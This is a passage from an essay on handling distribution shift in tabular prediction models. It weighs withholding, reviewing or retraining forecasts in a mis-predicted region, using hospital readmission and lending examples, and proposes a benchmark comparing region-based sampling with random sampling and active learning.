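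Withholding a forecast helps only when the fallback is better than the faulty forecast. In this example, if staff phone nobody by default, the patients in the region still get no call unless the hospital changes that default. Withholding can even do harm, because a model that understates every risk in a region may still rank the patients there correctly, and staff would lose that ranking.

Review helps only if the reviewer knows something that the model does not, such as that a patient lives alone. If a nurse could make the right decision for $10 a patient, review would gain $30 a patient in a real region and lose $10 in a false one, so it would break even if the region had a one-in-four chance of being real. Assuming that the nurse decides correctly is generous, because a nurse who sees a few patients a week from the region cannot tell a risk of 20% from one of 35%. That takes about 80 outcomes,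 even with unlimited source data.

These costs suggest a looser threshold than the usual 5%. Suppose half of all hospitals have a region like this one and the others have no change. With 1,000 target outcomes and unlimited source data, a search over 100 candidate regions that keeps the chance of any false finding at 5% detects the region about 37% of the time. The expected annual cost per hospital is then about $12,600 from missed regions and $500 from false ones. Allowing a 20% chance of a false finding raises detection to about 52% and lowers the total from $13,100 to $11,600. The saving is modest, but it shows that 5% is too strict for an action that is cheap and easy to reverse.

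A false region does more harm when the restriction withholds something people want. A bank that stops using its model in a region may end up refusing loans there, which would harm people for no reason if the region were false. Small groups are more exposed to this risk, because chance differences are larger where there are fewer cases. Liu and colleagues point out that collecting extra data from a marginalised group also raises concerns about privacy and about drawing people into arrangements that exploit them. Both rules for Puerto Rico apply only to women, so an employer or lender that treated those women differently could well be discriminating by sex.

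A restriction should also end when it is no longer needed. The hospital can test the region on new patients, and with about 1,000 a year there, it would have the 80 outcomes it needs in roughly a month. However, if the hospital phones everyone in the region, the calls lower the readmission rate from 35% to 31.5%, and the test then needs about 130 patients. If the calls worked much better than this, the rate could return to 20%, and the hospital might wrongly conclude that the region was never real. Leaving a few randomly chosen patients without a call would keep the calls from distorting the test, but it may be hard to justify once the hospital believes that calls help.

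### A fair contest between the actions

Researchers could use existing data to test whether regions are worth acting on. The benchmark by Liu and colleagues has 169 source-target pairs from seven of its settings. *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* has 15 yes/no prediction tasks, each with its own shift, from finance, education, public policy, health care and civic participation.

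For each pair, the organisers would fix a budget of target outcomes, perhaps 250, 1,000 and 4,000, and charge every method for all the outcomes it uses, including those it spends on finding a region. The methods would be:

- random sampling, followed by retraining for everyone
- random sampling, followed by one correction to all forecasts
- active learning, which picks the cases whose outcomes should improve the model most
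- searching for a region with part of the budget and sampling from it with the rest
- searching for a region with the whole budget and updating the model only there

The most important method missing from the existing comparison is active learning, which also chooses where to collect data but doesn't need a readable rule. Liu and colleagues note that active-learning methods for new domains usually assume that only the mix of cases has changed, so they might perform poorly when the relationship between outcome and covariates changes. This is a good reason to expect regions to work better, and it is easy to test.

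The organisers should score the methods on random target cases that no method has used. They should report the loss of the forecasts as well as accuracy, so that a rule that predicts "under $50,000" for everyone cannot win despite misclassifying every high earner. They should also report each method's performance in its own worst subgroup, chosen in the same way for all methods.

The number of pairs matters more than the number of models. If sampling from a region beats random sampling in 65% of pairs, a test needs about 85 independent pairs to distinguish this from a coin toss with 80% power. With 15 tasks, it would do so only about 17% of the time. The 169 pairs provide less evidence than 169 independent pairs would, because they share only six sources. Testing a model trained in California in 50 other places does not give 50 independent results, so the organisers would need to vary the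 source as well.

Acting on a region should work best, by the arithmetic for retraining, when there are a few hundred or a few thousand outcomes, and should lose its advantage when there are many more. With very few outcomes, the search for regions should fail, and random sampling with a single correction to all forecasts should do best. If acting on regions did not work best for any number of outcomes, regions would still be useful as clues to missing variables or recording errors, but there would be little reason to sample or retrain by them.
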